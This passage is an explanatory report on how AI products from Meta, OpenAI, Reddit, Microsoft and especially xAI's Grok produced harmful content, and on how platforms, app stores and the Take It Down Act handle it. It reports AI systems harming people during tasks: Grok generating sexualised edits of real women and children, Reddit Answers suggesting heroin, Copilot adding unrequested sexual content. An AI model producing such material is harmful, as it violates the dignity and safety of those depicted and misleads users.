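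Meta banned direct impersonation of celebrities but allowed chatbots labelled as parody. Some of the chatbots had no such label, according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly allowed unauthorized celebrity AI chatbots on its services*, and these broke the rule regardless of who built them. The employee's two Swift chatbots carried the word "parody", so they may have complied with the impersonation rule. On sexual content, Meta acknowledged that the chatbots had violated its policies and blamed failures of enforcement, according to The Annapurna Express' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*. This is the most open admission of a breach among these cases.

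The employee was a product lead. Meta said the chatbots were only for testing, but Reuters found them widely available. Three chatbots, including the two of Swift, had more than 10 million interactions with users before Meta took them down. One employee building a chatbot is weaker evidence of company approval than a document that three departments signed off on, but Meta can't attribute these three chatbots to anonymous users.

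Each conversation was private, so Swift could not see the messages a chatbot with her name was sending people. Meta deleted about a dozen of the chatbots shortly before Reuters published its report.

### Sora and the likenesses of the living and the dead

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, launched the video app Sora in September 2025. Users could make realistic videos of themselves, and of friends and others who had given permission. OpenAI called this an "opt-in" policy for the voice and likeness of living people. But users also made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025).

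This broke OpenAI's rule, which is unusual because it works as a promise about what the app will and won't generate. Only OpenAI can keep that promise. If the app had refused, users would have had nothing to post. *Forgiveness Before Permission* notes that OpenAI had already listed the misuse of likenesses as a risk in Sora's system card, a document describing the model and its risks.

Cranston took his complaint to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October OpenAI, the union, Cranston and several talent agencies published a joint statement on better protection. MPR News (2025) reported that OpenAI also promised to remove existing videos that did not comply. The union's director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, had argued a week earlier that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material themselves.

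The same app's videos of Martin Luther King Jr. were arguably worse, but they broke no clear rule. They showed King stealing from a grocery shop, fleeing the police and saying racist things, The Public's Radio reported, and they spread widely on other social media. The opt-in policy covered only living people. OpenAI had not specified any policy on dead people, according to CBS News' *OpenAI blocks Sora 2 users from using MLK Jr.'s likeness*.

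Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune that King's daughter Bernice objected to the "demeaning" use of his image. OpenAI blocked new videos of King on 16 October, about three weeks after the launch, and let representatives of other dead public figures request the same. It maintained that it had strong free-speech reasons to allow depictions of historical figures. Families therefore had to know about the videos and ask for a block, while living people were supposed to be protected by default.

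### Harmful output without a clear breach

Volunteers moderate Reddit's communities, which are called subreddits. In 2025 a feature named Reddit Answers was adding AI-written "Related Answers" to discussions in the company's mobile app. A user reading a thread in a subreddit for family doctors noticed that the feature suggested heroin and kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects, to people interested in managing pain. Moderators could not switch the feature off in their communities, according to 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin*.

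The moderators complained that the answer would harm people, not that it broke Reddit's own rules, so on that basis it was not a breach. But Reddit still treated users and its AI unequally. If a user recommends heroin in a medical subreddit, a moderator can delete the comment within minutes. Moderators could not delete answers from Reddit Answers, which the company placed beside their discussions even though no one there had asked it a question.

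By mid-October 2025, Reddit had changed where the answers appeared. The family doctors' subreddit still kept a warning at the top of its page urging users to ignore anything the feature told them, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025).

In an older case, Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board in March 2024 about Copilot Designer, the company's image generator, as Fortune (2024) reported. His main worry was that the tool could add sexual or otherwise harmful content to pictures when the user had asked for something harmless, according to ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. A usage policy is little help with this problem, because Microsoft could not reasonably suspend a user for a picture the user had not wanted.

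Jones had raised the problem inside the company for three months. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* reported that he had also recommended withdrawing the tool until it had better safeguards and that, by his account, Microsoft refused. His letters concern a product defect and don't identify content that Microsoft punished users for making, so they can't show a double standard.

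### How the cases differ

| Case | How it reached people | Would a user have broken a rule? | Did staff approve it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's image generator, 2024 | Shown to the user who asked | No clear rule | No, but they had warnings | Refused to withdraw the tool, according to Jones |
| Grok, antisemitism, July 2025 | Grok's public replies | Yes | The blunt tone, not the posts | Replies paused after 16 hours |
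| Meta's chatbot guidelines, August 2025 | Private chats | Very probably, if posted (race) | Yes, in writing | Passages on children removed after Reuters asked |
| Meta's celebrity chatbots, August 2025 | Private chats | Yes | An employee built at least three | About a dozen deleted before Reuters published |
| Sora, Cranston, October 2025 | Videos made by users | Yes | No | Joint statement about three weeks after launch |
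| Sora, King, October 2025 | Videos shared by users | No stated rule | Allowed by default | Blocked about three weeks after launch |
| Reddit Answers, October 2025 | Shown beside discussions | No clear rule | No sign of it | Moved, but not withdrawn |
| Grok, Holocaust denial, November 2025 | Grok's public post | Probably | No sign of it | Still up after two days, later deleted |
| Grok, home address, late 2025 | Grok's public reply | Yes, if the address was right | No sign of it | Unknown |
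| Grok, football disasters, March 2026 | Grok's public posts | Arguably | No sign of it | Some removed within days |

The content ranges from hate speech to drug advice, so no single filter would have prevented all of it. A nudity filter would not catch a home address, which is dangerous only in some conversations.

Strangers could see Grok's posts and complain within hours, but Meta's guidelines and private chats came to light only after journalists obtained an internal document or tested the chatbots themselves. Public posts are therefore easier to count, which probably exaggerates Grok's share of the problem.

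How readily a company fixes a violation depends more on what the fix requires than on whether staff approved the behavior. Meta had approved its guidelines at a senior level and changed them within weeks of a journalist's questions, while nobody appears to have approved the Holocaust denial that stayed up for two days. Deleting a post or a paragraph is easy. Microsoft would have had to withdraw a product, and Reddit would have had to give up a feature it was expanding, and neither did.

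The companies also tended to act after a complaint from someone with influence, such as a football club, a film star or an international news agency. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) said of OpenAI's agreements over King and Cranston, "That's all well and good if you're famous". But ordinary users were among those who complained about Grok in July 2025, and Reddit responded to its volunteer moderators. News coverage also favours famous victims, so quick repairs for unknown people may have gone unreported.

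## Why are the rules enforced against users and not against the model?

X can close the account of a user who posts a sexualised edit of a stranger's photograph, but it left Grok's account open even though Grok posted huge numbers of them. The reason is partly technical, because X designed its penalties and detection software for people who upload pictures. But it is mainly commercial. The people who could have stopped Grok wanted more people to use it, and they had ignored warnings from their own staff.

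### Penalties for people with accounts

X measures its enforcement in accounts. Fortune (2024) reported that X suspended 5.3 million accounts in the first half of 2024, not including spam, up from 1.6 million in the first half of 2022. Suspension works as a penalty because people who lose their accounts also lose their audience and sometimes their income.

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, spoke to the media about sexualised pictures that Grok had made of her. Shortly afterwards, according to *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026), she lost her verification badge and her account stopped earning money. The timing doesn't prove that X was retaliating, but X could not have imposed the same loss of income on Grok's account, which earned none.

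Suspending Grok would not deter it, because a chatbot comes back from a suspension with the same training, as Grok did after half an hour offline in August 2025. A suspension also takes the chatbot away from everyone who uses it for something harmless. A repair would help, such as a new filter, more training or the removal of image editing, but engineers and product managers make those changes, not the moderators who suspend accounts. Safety staff at X struggled to work out which team at xAI to take their concerns to, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin based on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees.

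### The enforcer owns the model

X loses almost nothing by suspending one user, but restricting Grok makes one of its own products less attractive. In 2025 Musk was pushing hard for growth. Siddiqui and colleagues report that he promoted a new measure, "user active seconds", to track how long people talked to the chatbot.

xAI also became more relaxed about sexual material. It had originally advised staff who labelled Grok's output to skip such material, so that the model would not learn to make it. By summer 2025 that had changed, and one person who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. This person had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the spring and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them.

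The 90% figure is one unnamed person's estimate, and it matters less than when the companies learned of the problem. X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that this was on 28 December 2025. But two of the Post's sources said X's safety teams had by then repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. A post on X about Grok undressing women had also received more than 27 million views in June. The companies may have meant that they learned of the December surge on that day, but they almost certainly knew about the practice before then.

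The scandal did not hurt Grok's popularity. Average daily downloads of the app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, according to figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower that Siddiqui and colleagues quote. Some of the new users may have heard about Grok in the news, so the increase doesn't show how many wanted to undress people in images. But it gave xAI little commercial reason to act quickly. Virginia's attorney general, who sued in November 2026, alleges that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in allowing such images, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegation.

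Ownership can't be the whole explanation, because Google owns Gemini and behaved differently. DiResta and Szóka point out that when Gemini drew Black and Asian Nazis, which was embarrassing but legal, Google switched off the model's image generation until it had a fix. Google probably had more to lose than xAI from a chatbot that shocked people. xAI had advertised Grok as edgy from the start, and in February 2026 a former employee claimed that Musk was "actively" trying to make it "more unhinged" (Ha, 2026, *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*).

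### Software that looks for known pictures

Ars Technica reported that X finds most of the CSAM on its platform automatically, by hash matching. The software turns an image into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known CSAM. This works well against people who share known images, but it can't detect an image Grok has just generated, because that image's hash is not on any list.

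Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* gives a rough idea of how much this could miss. X reported about 57,000 instances of CSAM a month in 2024. If Grok had kept up the rate CCDH estimated for early January, it would have made more than 62,000 sexualised images of children in a month. The comparison is loose because CCDH's estimate is uncertain, many sexualised images of children do not meet the legal definition of CSAM, and Grok did not keep up that rate for a month.

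Matching is even less useful for pictures of adults. X belongs to StopNCII, a scheme in which people submit intimate images of themselves so that member companies can block copies. A woman can't submit a picture she doesn't know about, and she would have no reason to submit an ordinary holiday photograph that somebody later gives to Grok. DiResta and Szóka add that a company can often recognise CSAM by looking at it, but a nude picture of an adult doesn't show whether she consented.

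These are serious problems for a company that only hosts pictures, but xAI has the original photograph, the written request and the finished image before anyone else sees the result. A request to undress a woman in somebody else's post is a strong sign that she hasn't agreed to it.

xAI now says it uses this information. In November 2026 the company stated that its software screens "every prompt before an image is generated" and checks every output afterwards, according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. It did not say when these checks began. Oregon, which sued at the same time as Virginia, alleges that Grok lacked adequate filtering of prompts and outputs, although this was standard in the industry. If the checks were already running in January, they worked badly. If they weren't, xAI could have added them before it let Grok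 edit strangers' photographs in public.

### How many people worked on safety?

Siddiqui and colleagues also report that xAI's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok's help, so its size doesn't show how many people were supposed to stop Grok from undressing women. Other safety responsibilities lay with a small group of senior leaders, three of whom announced in early December that they were leaving. X also had its own safety teams.

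The number comes from two unnamed people, and neither company answered the Post's detailed questions. If correct, it suggests that safety was a low priority at xAI. It is weaker evidence that the undressing continued because nobody had time to notice it, since X's teams had noticed the risk and told management.

Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, who also says his warnings were ignored. Kim claims that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors about safety and that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on the subject. If Kim and the Post's sources are right, a larger team might only have produced more warnings for management to ignore. xAI did start recruiting more safety staff after the scandal.

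### X's case for punishing users

X would deny that it has a double standard. It says that AI-made content falls under the same rules as everything else, and in January it warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On this view, the user creates the image and Grok is only the tool, so X enforces the rule by punishing the user.

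The best-known version of this argument came from a user of X, who wrote that criticising Grok was "like blaming a pen for writing something bad", because the person holding the pen decides what to write. Soap Central's *We're not kidding* recounts that Musk replied with his warning about consequences. He did not make the comparison himself, but he gave it a large audience and did not disagree with it. The company's position has hardly changed since. In November, it said that people who tried to make such images with Grok Imagine had deliberately violated its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards".

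X's warning, however, covered only illegal content. Its rules at the time also prohibited "graphic objectification that sexually objectifies an individual without their consent", as DiResta and Szóka quote them. A bikini edit of a real woman could therefore break X's rules without being covered by the warning, if it was legal where the user lived.

### What the enforcement figures count

xAI has figures to show that it punishes users. In the complaint it filed against one of them in July 2026, it stated that it had suspended 52,222 accounts that year and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the clearing house to which US online services must report suspected child sexual exploitation. These reports had led to at least 244 arrests, according to the passage quoted in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*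 (2026). That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, although some investigations may still be under way.

The running total of 73,604 reports in July is lower than one the same company gave in April, which shouldn't be possible. On 22 April Fernández (2026), who handles xAI's relations with governments in the Americas, wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley that xAI had "already submitted over 127,000" reports in 2026. One of the two documents may include earlier reports that xAI later corrected, or they may cover different parts of the business. Neither document includes an explanation for the difference.

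NCMEC found that police could not act on more than 90% of the roughly 135,000 reports xAI sent in 2025, because they contained too little information about the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. NCMEC got nowhere with xAI and had to go to X, after which xAI sent all the reports again with more detail. By August 2026 xAI's reports had improved a good deal and included the user's prompts where relevant, according to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, so the 90% figure is a fair criticism only of its 2025 reports.

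A large number of reports is also hard to interpret. X and xAI together sent 116,850 in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, according to Oregon's complaint. Oregon treats the increase as evidence of poor safeguards, but the companies could treat it as evidence of good detection. Both could be right, because reports go up when there is more abuse and when a company looks harder for it.

The public can see how many users xAI suspended, but none of xAI's figures in the complaint measure how often Grok itself broke the same rules by making a forbidden image. X seems to keep such a count, since it told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that the number had fallen, but it gave no total.

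### Is Grok like a pen?

The comparison is right about the user. Someone who asks for a sexualised picture of a classmate has chosen to do harm, and would be to blame whether he used Grok, Photoshop or a pencil. Some users also worked hard to get around Grok's limits.

But unlike a pen, Grok can refuse a request, and xAI decides when it does. Musk said in January that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal", and that with its adult settings switched on in the United States it would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". xAI also can't easily combine the pen defence with the claim that users circumvented Grok's safeguards, because a pen has no safeguards to circumvent. If Grok does have them, xAI is responsible for how well they work, and AI Forensics found that plain requests got past them.

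A pen leaves the drawing to the person who holds it, but Grok makes the picture itself and then publishes it from its own account. Grok also runs on xAI's servers, where xAI can see every request. The comparison to a pen would fit better if people downloaded Grok and ran it on their own computers, where xAI could not see their requests.

In one lawsuit against xAI, the plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photograph of her at the age of 11, according to a news report that Techdirt quotes. If this is true, he is guilty of a terrible crime, but xAI's model would also have complied thousands of times, and a working check would have stopped him at the first request. The plaintiff says that xAI eventually reported him but sent only the original photograph.

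Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who shares X's general view of responsibility, has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what users do online. But he found it strange for xAI to sue a user for something xAI had enabled its own tool to do.

### The paywall

In January, X limited the Grok account's image features to paying subscribers but did not change its rules, which apply equally to subscribers. The limit could help enforce those rules only if paying made people behave better or made them easier to catch.

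Payment might help the company trace users, because subscribers give it their billing details. xAI's reports to NCMEC had been poor because they lacked information about users. However, anyone who tagged Grok in a public reply had already shown an account name, so X could suspend that account whether or not its owner paid. According to Fernández's letter, the reports improved because new software added names, email addresses and phone numbers. The letter does not mention payment details, and there is no public evidence that the paywall helped identify anybody.

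The paywall only partly restricted access, because subscribers kept their access and the standalone app remained free. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* also called the paywall "pretty leaky".

The paywall turned a feature that was breaking X's rules into a reason to pay for X. Some users who asked Grok for a picture now got a reply that encouraged them to subscribe, and critics accused X of charging for abuse instead of stopping it. The paywall may not have made much money, since X gave up a lot of free use at a time when Musk wanted usage to grow. X has not published how many people subscribed as a result.

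### Apple, Google and the apps they ban

Apple and Google set rules for app developers, much as X does for its users. They check apps against those rules and can remove any that break them. Both ban apps that digitally undress people. In January 2026 three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked them to remove X and Grok from their stores until Musk had dealt with the problem. The senators wrote that doing nothing "would make a mockery of your moderation practices" (Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). They also pointed out that both companies, under pressure from the US government, had quickly removed apps that let people report the activities of immigration officers.

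Neither store removed X or Grok, and at the end of January DiResta and Szóka wrote that the stores had not responded. They suggested this was because people use X and Grok for many legitimate purposes, which a ban would also have stopped, and because Musk often sues those who cross him. The legitimate uses are a fair reason to treat Grok differently from an app that only undresses people. They do not justify doing nothing, because X could have had its apps restored by temporarily switching off image editing.

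Apple had acted, but in private. It told the senators in a letter obtained by NBC News that it had found that both X and Grok violated its guidelines and had asked the developers for a plan to improve their moderation. Apple rejected an update of Grok because the changes did not go far enough. It then accepted a new version of X but rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. After further changes, Apple decided that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. NBC News published its story about the letter on the same day as its report that Grok was still making sexualised images of real people.

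Apple handled this better than X handled Grok's account, since it told the developer that the app was breaking the rules and threatened a penalty. The threat may have contributed to xAI's changes in January, but governments and the press were also pressing the company, so its effect is hard to isolate. But Apple kept the violation secret from people downloading the app. No similar account of what Google did has emerged.

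Smaller apps were treated less leniently, at least after someone complained. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 nudification apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Apple removed several such apps (Pal, 2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*).

When nobody complained, the stores also missed many small apps. The Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates technology companies, set up four accounts for an invented 13-year-old boy, two in each store. It searched for 14 terms such as "face swap" and "AI photo editor", downloaded the first 15 results for each and tested them on AI-generated pictures of fictional women. The accounts could get 135 apps that undressed the women or put them into sexual images or videos, according to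 the group's report *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026). Both stores also showed the accounts advertisements for such apps.

The stores enforce this rule poorly in general, so their failure to remove Grok was not simply favouritism towards a famous company. They also have a financial interest in the apps because they collect fees on sales, though the size of that interest is uncertain. The Tech Transparency Project's figure for the 135 apps' worldwide earnings is $3.9 billion. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) describes this as revenue of Apple and Google, but the stores would have received only a share, and some of the money probably came from ordinary photo editing.

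Three days after the group asked for comment, Apple announced an explicit ban on apps that generate non-consensual intimate imagery and tightened its rule against hidden features. Apple said developers often add the undressing tools after it has approved an app, and that it had removed 28 of the apps before it received the group's findings, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026). Google said it had suspended the apps that broke its rules.

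The three senators wrote to both companies again on 18 November, this time asking how they monitor apps after approval, according to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026). The senators asked for answers by 9 December. On 3 December, Grok was still available in both stores.

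## What happens when a victim asks for the image to be removed?

Once a picture has been posted, the person in it can ask the platform to remove it. Until May 2026, federal law did not require X to remove a non-consensual nude when an adult reported it, unless she owned the copyright in the picture. A 2024 experiment shows how much that exception mattered.

### Two ways to report the same picture

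*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* describes an experiment on X that used AI-generated nude pictures of five women who do not exist. The researchers ran the pictures through facial recognition and reverse image searches to make sure they did not resemble anyone real. They then posted all five from each of ten new X accounts. They reported 25 of the 50 posts as non-consensual nudity, which X's own policy banned, and the other 25 as copyright infringement. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, requires platforms to act promptly on a valid copyright notice.

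X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, but none of the other 25 during the three weeks the researchers watched. It never replied to the reports about those 25. X also temporarily suspended the five accounts in the copyright group. The other five accounts faced no consequences, despite X's promise of permanent suspension.

Both groups contained the same five pictures, so the content can't explain the difference. X seems to have handled the copyright reports in batches, one for each invented woman, so the 25 removals may reflect only about five decisions. Even five removals out of five against none out of five would be hard to attribute to chance. The posts averaged eight views each, and those reported for copyright were about as obscure as the others, so a low priority for obscure posts wouldn't explain the difference either.

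Unlike the copyright form, X's nudity form also asked for official identification, which may have counted against reports from women who don't exist. But X did not ask for anything further after receiving the nudity reports, although it had asked for more information when an early copyright notice was too brief.

Qiwei Li, who led the study, concluded that X "responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies" (quoted in Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*). That is a fair description of X in 2024. Legal pressure seems to work less well elsewhere. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that web hosts took down only 4% of web addresses within 48 hours, and that most reports of non-commercial intimate images concerned small websites.

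Copyright is also a poor substitute for a privacy law. It normally belongs to the photographer, so a woman can claim it for a selfie but not for a picture that a friend took. If Grok edits her selfie, she can at least argue that the result copies her photograph. To file a claim, she has to give her name and street address, and X passes her details on to the person who posted the picture. In a pilot test, the researchers found that X removed only the post they had reported and left up an identical picture, even when it came from the same account.

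### What victims go through

*Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, describes interviews with 13 adults in the United States who had tried to report intimate images of themselves to various platforms. Of the ten who could say how long it took before they were able to stop reporting, three needed less than a day and the rest needed between several months and two or three years. Two others were still reporting. Stopping did not always mean that the images were gone, because some participants deliberately avoided finding out about new copies.

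The reporting forms caused some of the trouble. After someone used one participant's stolen erotic photographs in a fake Instagram account, the participant had to choose between reporting impersonation, harassment or inappropriate content. A woman who had blocked a man for threatening her on Reddit could no longer report him. Another participant had to find their own stolen photographs on a website and submit screenshots, and did this five more times when reports failed or the pictures reappeared.

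Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these experiences are. The researchers recruited some of them through a victims' organisation, which may have attracted people with difficult cases. On the other hand, they did not look for people who had given up before making a report.

Ashley St. Clair knows the owner of X, but that did not help her much when she tried to get an image removed in January 2026. She told The Guardian that she had complained to X and that it had "not even removed" a picture that Grok had made by undressing her in a childhood photograph. By her account, X also restricted her from communicating with Grok. Gizmodo's *Here’s When Elon Musk Will Finally Have to Reckon With His Nonconsensual Porn Generator* reports that the picture eventually came down, apparently after her followers and the press had taken up the case. Most people in her position don't have a million followers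 or access to reporters.

A streamer known as BrookeAB, whose selfie Grok had edited in public, asked on X whether "anything legally" could be done. She was more concerned that X's official AI was making suggestive pictures of her than that people on the internet edit photographs, as quoted in Spitfire News' *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?*

The Take It Down Act requires less than Senator Amy Klobuchar, a co-sponsor, implied during the scandal. She promised that it would "soon require" X to change.

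### The crime of publishing

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove such images on request. The criminal ban took effect when President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025, and platforms had a year from then to prepare for the removal requirement.

The crime is to use an online service to "knowingly publish" such an image. If the picture is AI-made and shows an adult, a prosecutor also has to prove that:

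- the picture is intimate, shows an identifiable person and looks real to a reasonable viewer (the Act calls this a "digital forgery");
- the person did not consent to its publication;
- she had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- it is not a matter of public concern;
- whoever published it meant to harm her, or did harm her mentally, financially or in her reputation.

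If the picture shows a minor, the prosecutor must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for pictures of adults and three for pictures of minors. Threatening to publish is also a crime. In April 2026, a 37-year-old man from Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Act, according to Gizmodo's *FTC’s Strict Anti-Deepfake Rule Kicks In Today*.

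The Act does not make it a crime to create a fake nude and keep it. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) calls this a loophole and notes that the United Kingdom, South Korea and Australia have gone further. The man who makes a nude of his colleague in a private chat and shows it to nobody has therefore broken X's current rules but not this law.

### The duty to remove

Since 19 May 2026, the removal process has worked as follows:

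1. The person in the picture, or somebody she has authorised, sends the platform a written request. It has to include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the picture and a short statement that she believes in good faith that she did not consent to it.
2. The platform must remove the picture as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at the latest.
3. Within the same 48 hours, it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies.
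4. If the platform fails, she can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC can seek a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation.

The Act does not give her a right to sue the platform, so she depends on the FTC to take up her complaint. The Act's list of what a request must contain does not include an official identity document. She doesn't need an account either. In a letter in May, the FTC told platforms to consider how people without accounts could easily make a request. This matters for people whom Grok has undressed, because others can post their photographs on X even if they have never joined.

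The removal duty also addresses the problem with duplicates that the Michigan researchers found. The FTC's letter told platforms that victims do not have to report each copy separately and suggested hashing to keep a removed picture from coming back. But the Act covers only "identical" copies. If a user asks Grok for a second picture of the same woman in a slightly different pose, the woman has to find and report that one too.

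### Is a bikini picture intimate?

Congress took its definition of an "intimate visual depiction" from a 2022 law. The picture must show uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or a woman's nipple, sexual fluids on or from a person's body, or sexually explicit conduct. An ordinary bikini covers enough to keep a picture outside this definition, however humiliating the picture is.

Feldman (2026), in *Grok Fakes Are Digital Assault. Make Them a Crime*, writes that the Act prohibits deepfakes of people "engaged in intimate sexual acts". This is too narrow, since nudity alone is enough. The free-speech group FIRE's description, "certain explicit nudity or sexual conduct", is more accurate. Neither description would include the bikini.

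Much of what Grok made may therefore be outside the Act. Fontana and colleagues sorted the abusive requests they found in February and March 2026 into overlapping categories. Users asked Grok to make the person's clothing more revealing in 60% of cases, to put the person in a sexualised outfit in 54%, and to remove clothing or increase nudity in 42%. These figures describe what users requested, and some requests for "revealing" clothes will have produced nudity, so they only roughly indicate how many pictures the Act covers.

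The definition covers an image of a woman in a transparent bikini but not one of a woman in an opaque bikini. Its clause on sexual fluids could also apply to an image of someone who is fully dressed.

A picture of a child can be illegal even if the child is clothed. Courts use a set of criteria called the Dost test to decide whether a non-nude picture of a child is sexually exploitative, according to ITIF's *Ten Ways Policymakers Should Respond to the Grok Bikini Fiasco* (2026). They apply the test under older laws on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and the Take It Down Act leaves the prosecution of such pictures to those laws.

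An adult can still report a bikini edit under X's own policy, which has expressly prohibited sexualised edits since August 2026. But she gets no 48-hour deadline and has no right under the Act to complain to the FTC if X ignores her. She again has to rely on a company policy, like the one X did not act on in 2024. Feldman wants Congress to extend the Act to any misuse of a person's likeness and believes the First Amendment would allow this.

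The crime requires a picture that looks real, but the section on removal refers only to an "intimate visual depiction" and does not mention realism. Under that wording, a woman could probably have a cartoonish, obviously fake nude of herself removed even if nobody could go to prison for posting it.

### If Grok posted the picture

X is clearly a "covered platform", the Act's term for a service with the removal duty, because it primarily provides a forum for user-generated content. The duty applies to any intimate picture "published on the covered platform", whether a user or the company's own AI published it. X can't refuse a request by arguing that Grok's picture isn't user content, and it can comply without accepting that the picture is its own content. Who counts as the source matters much more in lawsuits over the picture.

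The same applies when a user makes a picture in the Grok app and posts it on X himself. He is then also the obvious person to prosecute.

It is harder to say who committed the crime when the Grok account posts the image. A user who asked for the picture in a public thread knew that the reply would be public, so a prosecutor could argue that he used Grok to publish it. The user might answer that he only asked for the picture and that the company's account published it.

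The Take It Down Act's criminal provisions may apply to xAI itself. They cover "any person", and Congress put the crime into the Communications Act, which defines a person to include a corporation. Ms. Magazine reads them more narrowly, as applying "only to any individuals who post" the content. The Communications Act has a defence for companies that merely provide access to a network, and the Take It Down Act extends it to the new crime. But the defence is for access to systems outside the company's control and does not cover creating the content, so it would fit poorly with a picture that xAI's own model made on xAI's own servers.

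xAI has a stronger defence in the word "knowingly". Nobody at the company saw most of these pictures before Grok posted them, and a model's output is not evidence that any employee knew about it. A prosecutor could reply that the companies had started a crisis protocol on 28 December, knew what kind of picture the account was posting and left the account running. But courts usually require knowledge of the facts that make an act a crime, which suggests that it would not be enough to know that some of several million pictures were criminal. The prosecutor would have to show knowledge that a particular picture showed a real woman who had not consented.

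Once a victim reports a picture, the company knows about it. But Grok has already published it by then, and a court might not treat leaving it up as publishing it again. No court has decided any of this. The Justice Department would also have to be willing to prosecute, and Gizmodo wrote in January that the Trump administration was unlikely to pursue Musk's companies.

### If nobody has posted the picture

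The standalone Grok app and website are harder to classify than X. A service is a covered platform if it primarily provides a forum for user-generated content, as X does, or if it is in the regular course of its business to "publish, curate, host, or make available" non-consensual intimate images.

Mary Anne Franks, a law professor whom Spitfire News interviewed about BrookeAB's case, drafted the template for several laws against sharing intimate images without consent. According to Harlan and colleagues, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, the victims' organisation she leads, objects that the Act's definition excludes services that consist mainly of content "preselected by the provider" rather than generated by users.

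The Act does contain this exclusion, but a service that regularly publishes or makes available non-consensual intimate images can't use it. The exclusion also fits an image generator badly, because xAI doesn't select Grok's pictures in advance. So the objection is stronger for a website with a fixed catalogue than for Grok.

Harlan and colleagues raise a problem closer to Grok's case. A chatbot that answers each person separately is hardly a forum, and they find it unclear what the Act requires of AI companies whose tools can generate intimate images but which do not present themselves as hosts of user content.

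The FTC has read the definition of a covered platform broadly, at least for businesses that specialise in undressing people in images. In a template for warning letters to such companies, the FTC (2026) stated that its staff had "reason to believe" that the recipient was a covered platform. The letter quotes both parts of the definition without specifying which applies, but the second fits better because these companies' whole business is making such images available. The FTC also states that the letter is not a formal finding, and a company could still challenge this reading in court.

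xAI could argue that Grok is different because it is a general-purpose assistant and the company forbids users to undress people with it. Against that, Grok has produced such pictures month after month, which could be "regular" enough. xAI's own terms might even help a victim. They classify Grok's output as "User Content", so xAI would be in an awkward position if it argued that a website on which people share that output has no user-generated content.

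Even if the standalone service is covered, the duty applies only to pictures "published" on it. The public links that Wired found on Grok's website in June would probably count as published, but a picture that stays in a user's private chat probably would not.

### Enforcement since May 2026

In the week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 companies, including X, Meta, Reddit, Apple and Microsoft, to remind them of their duties. Neither xAI nor its parent SpaceX was on the list. On 19 May, the FTC (2026) opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can complain about a platform that ignores a valid request or has no process for making one.

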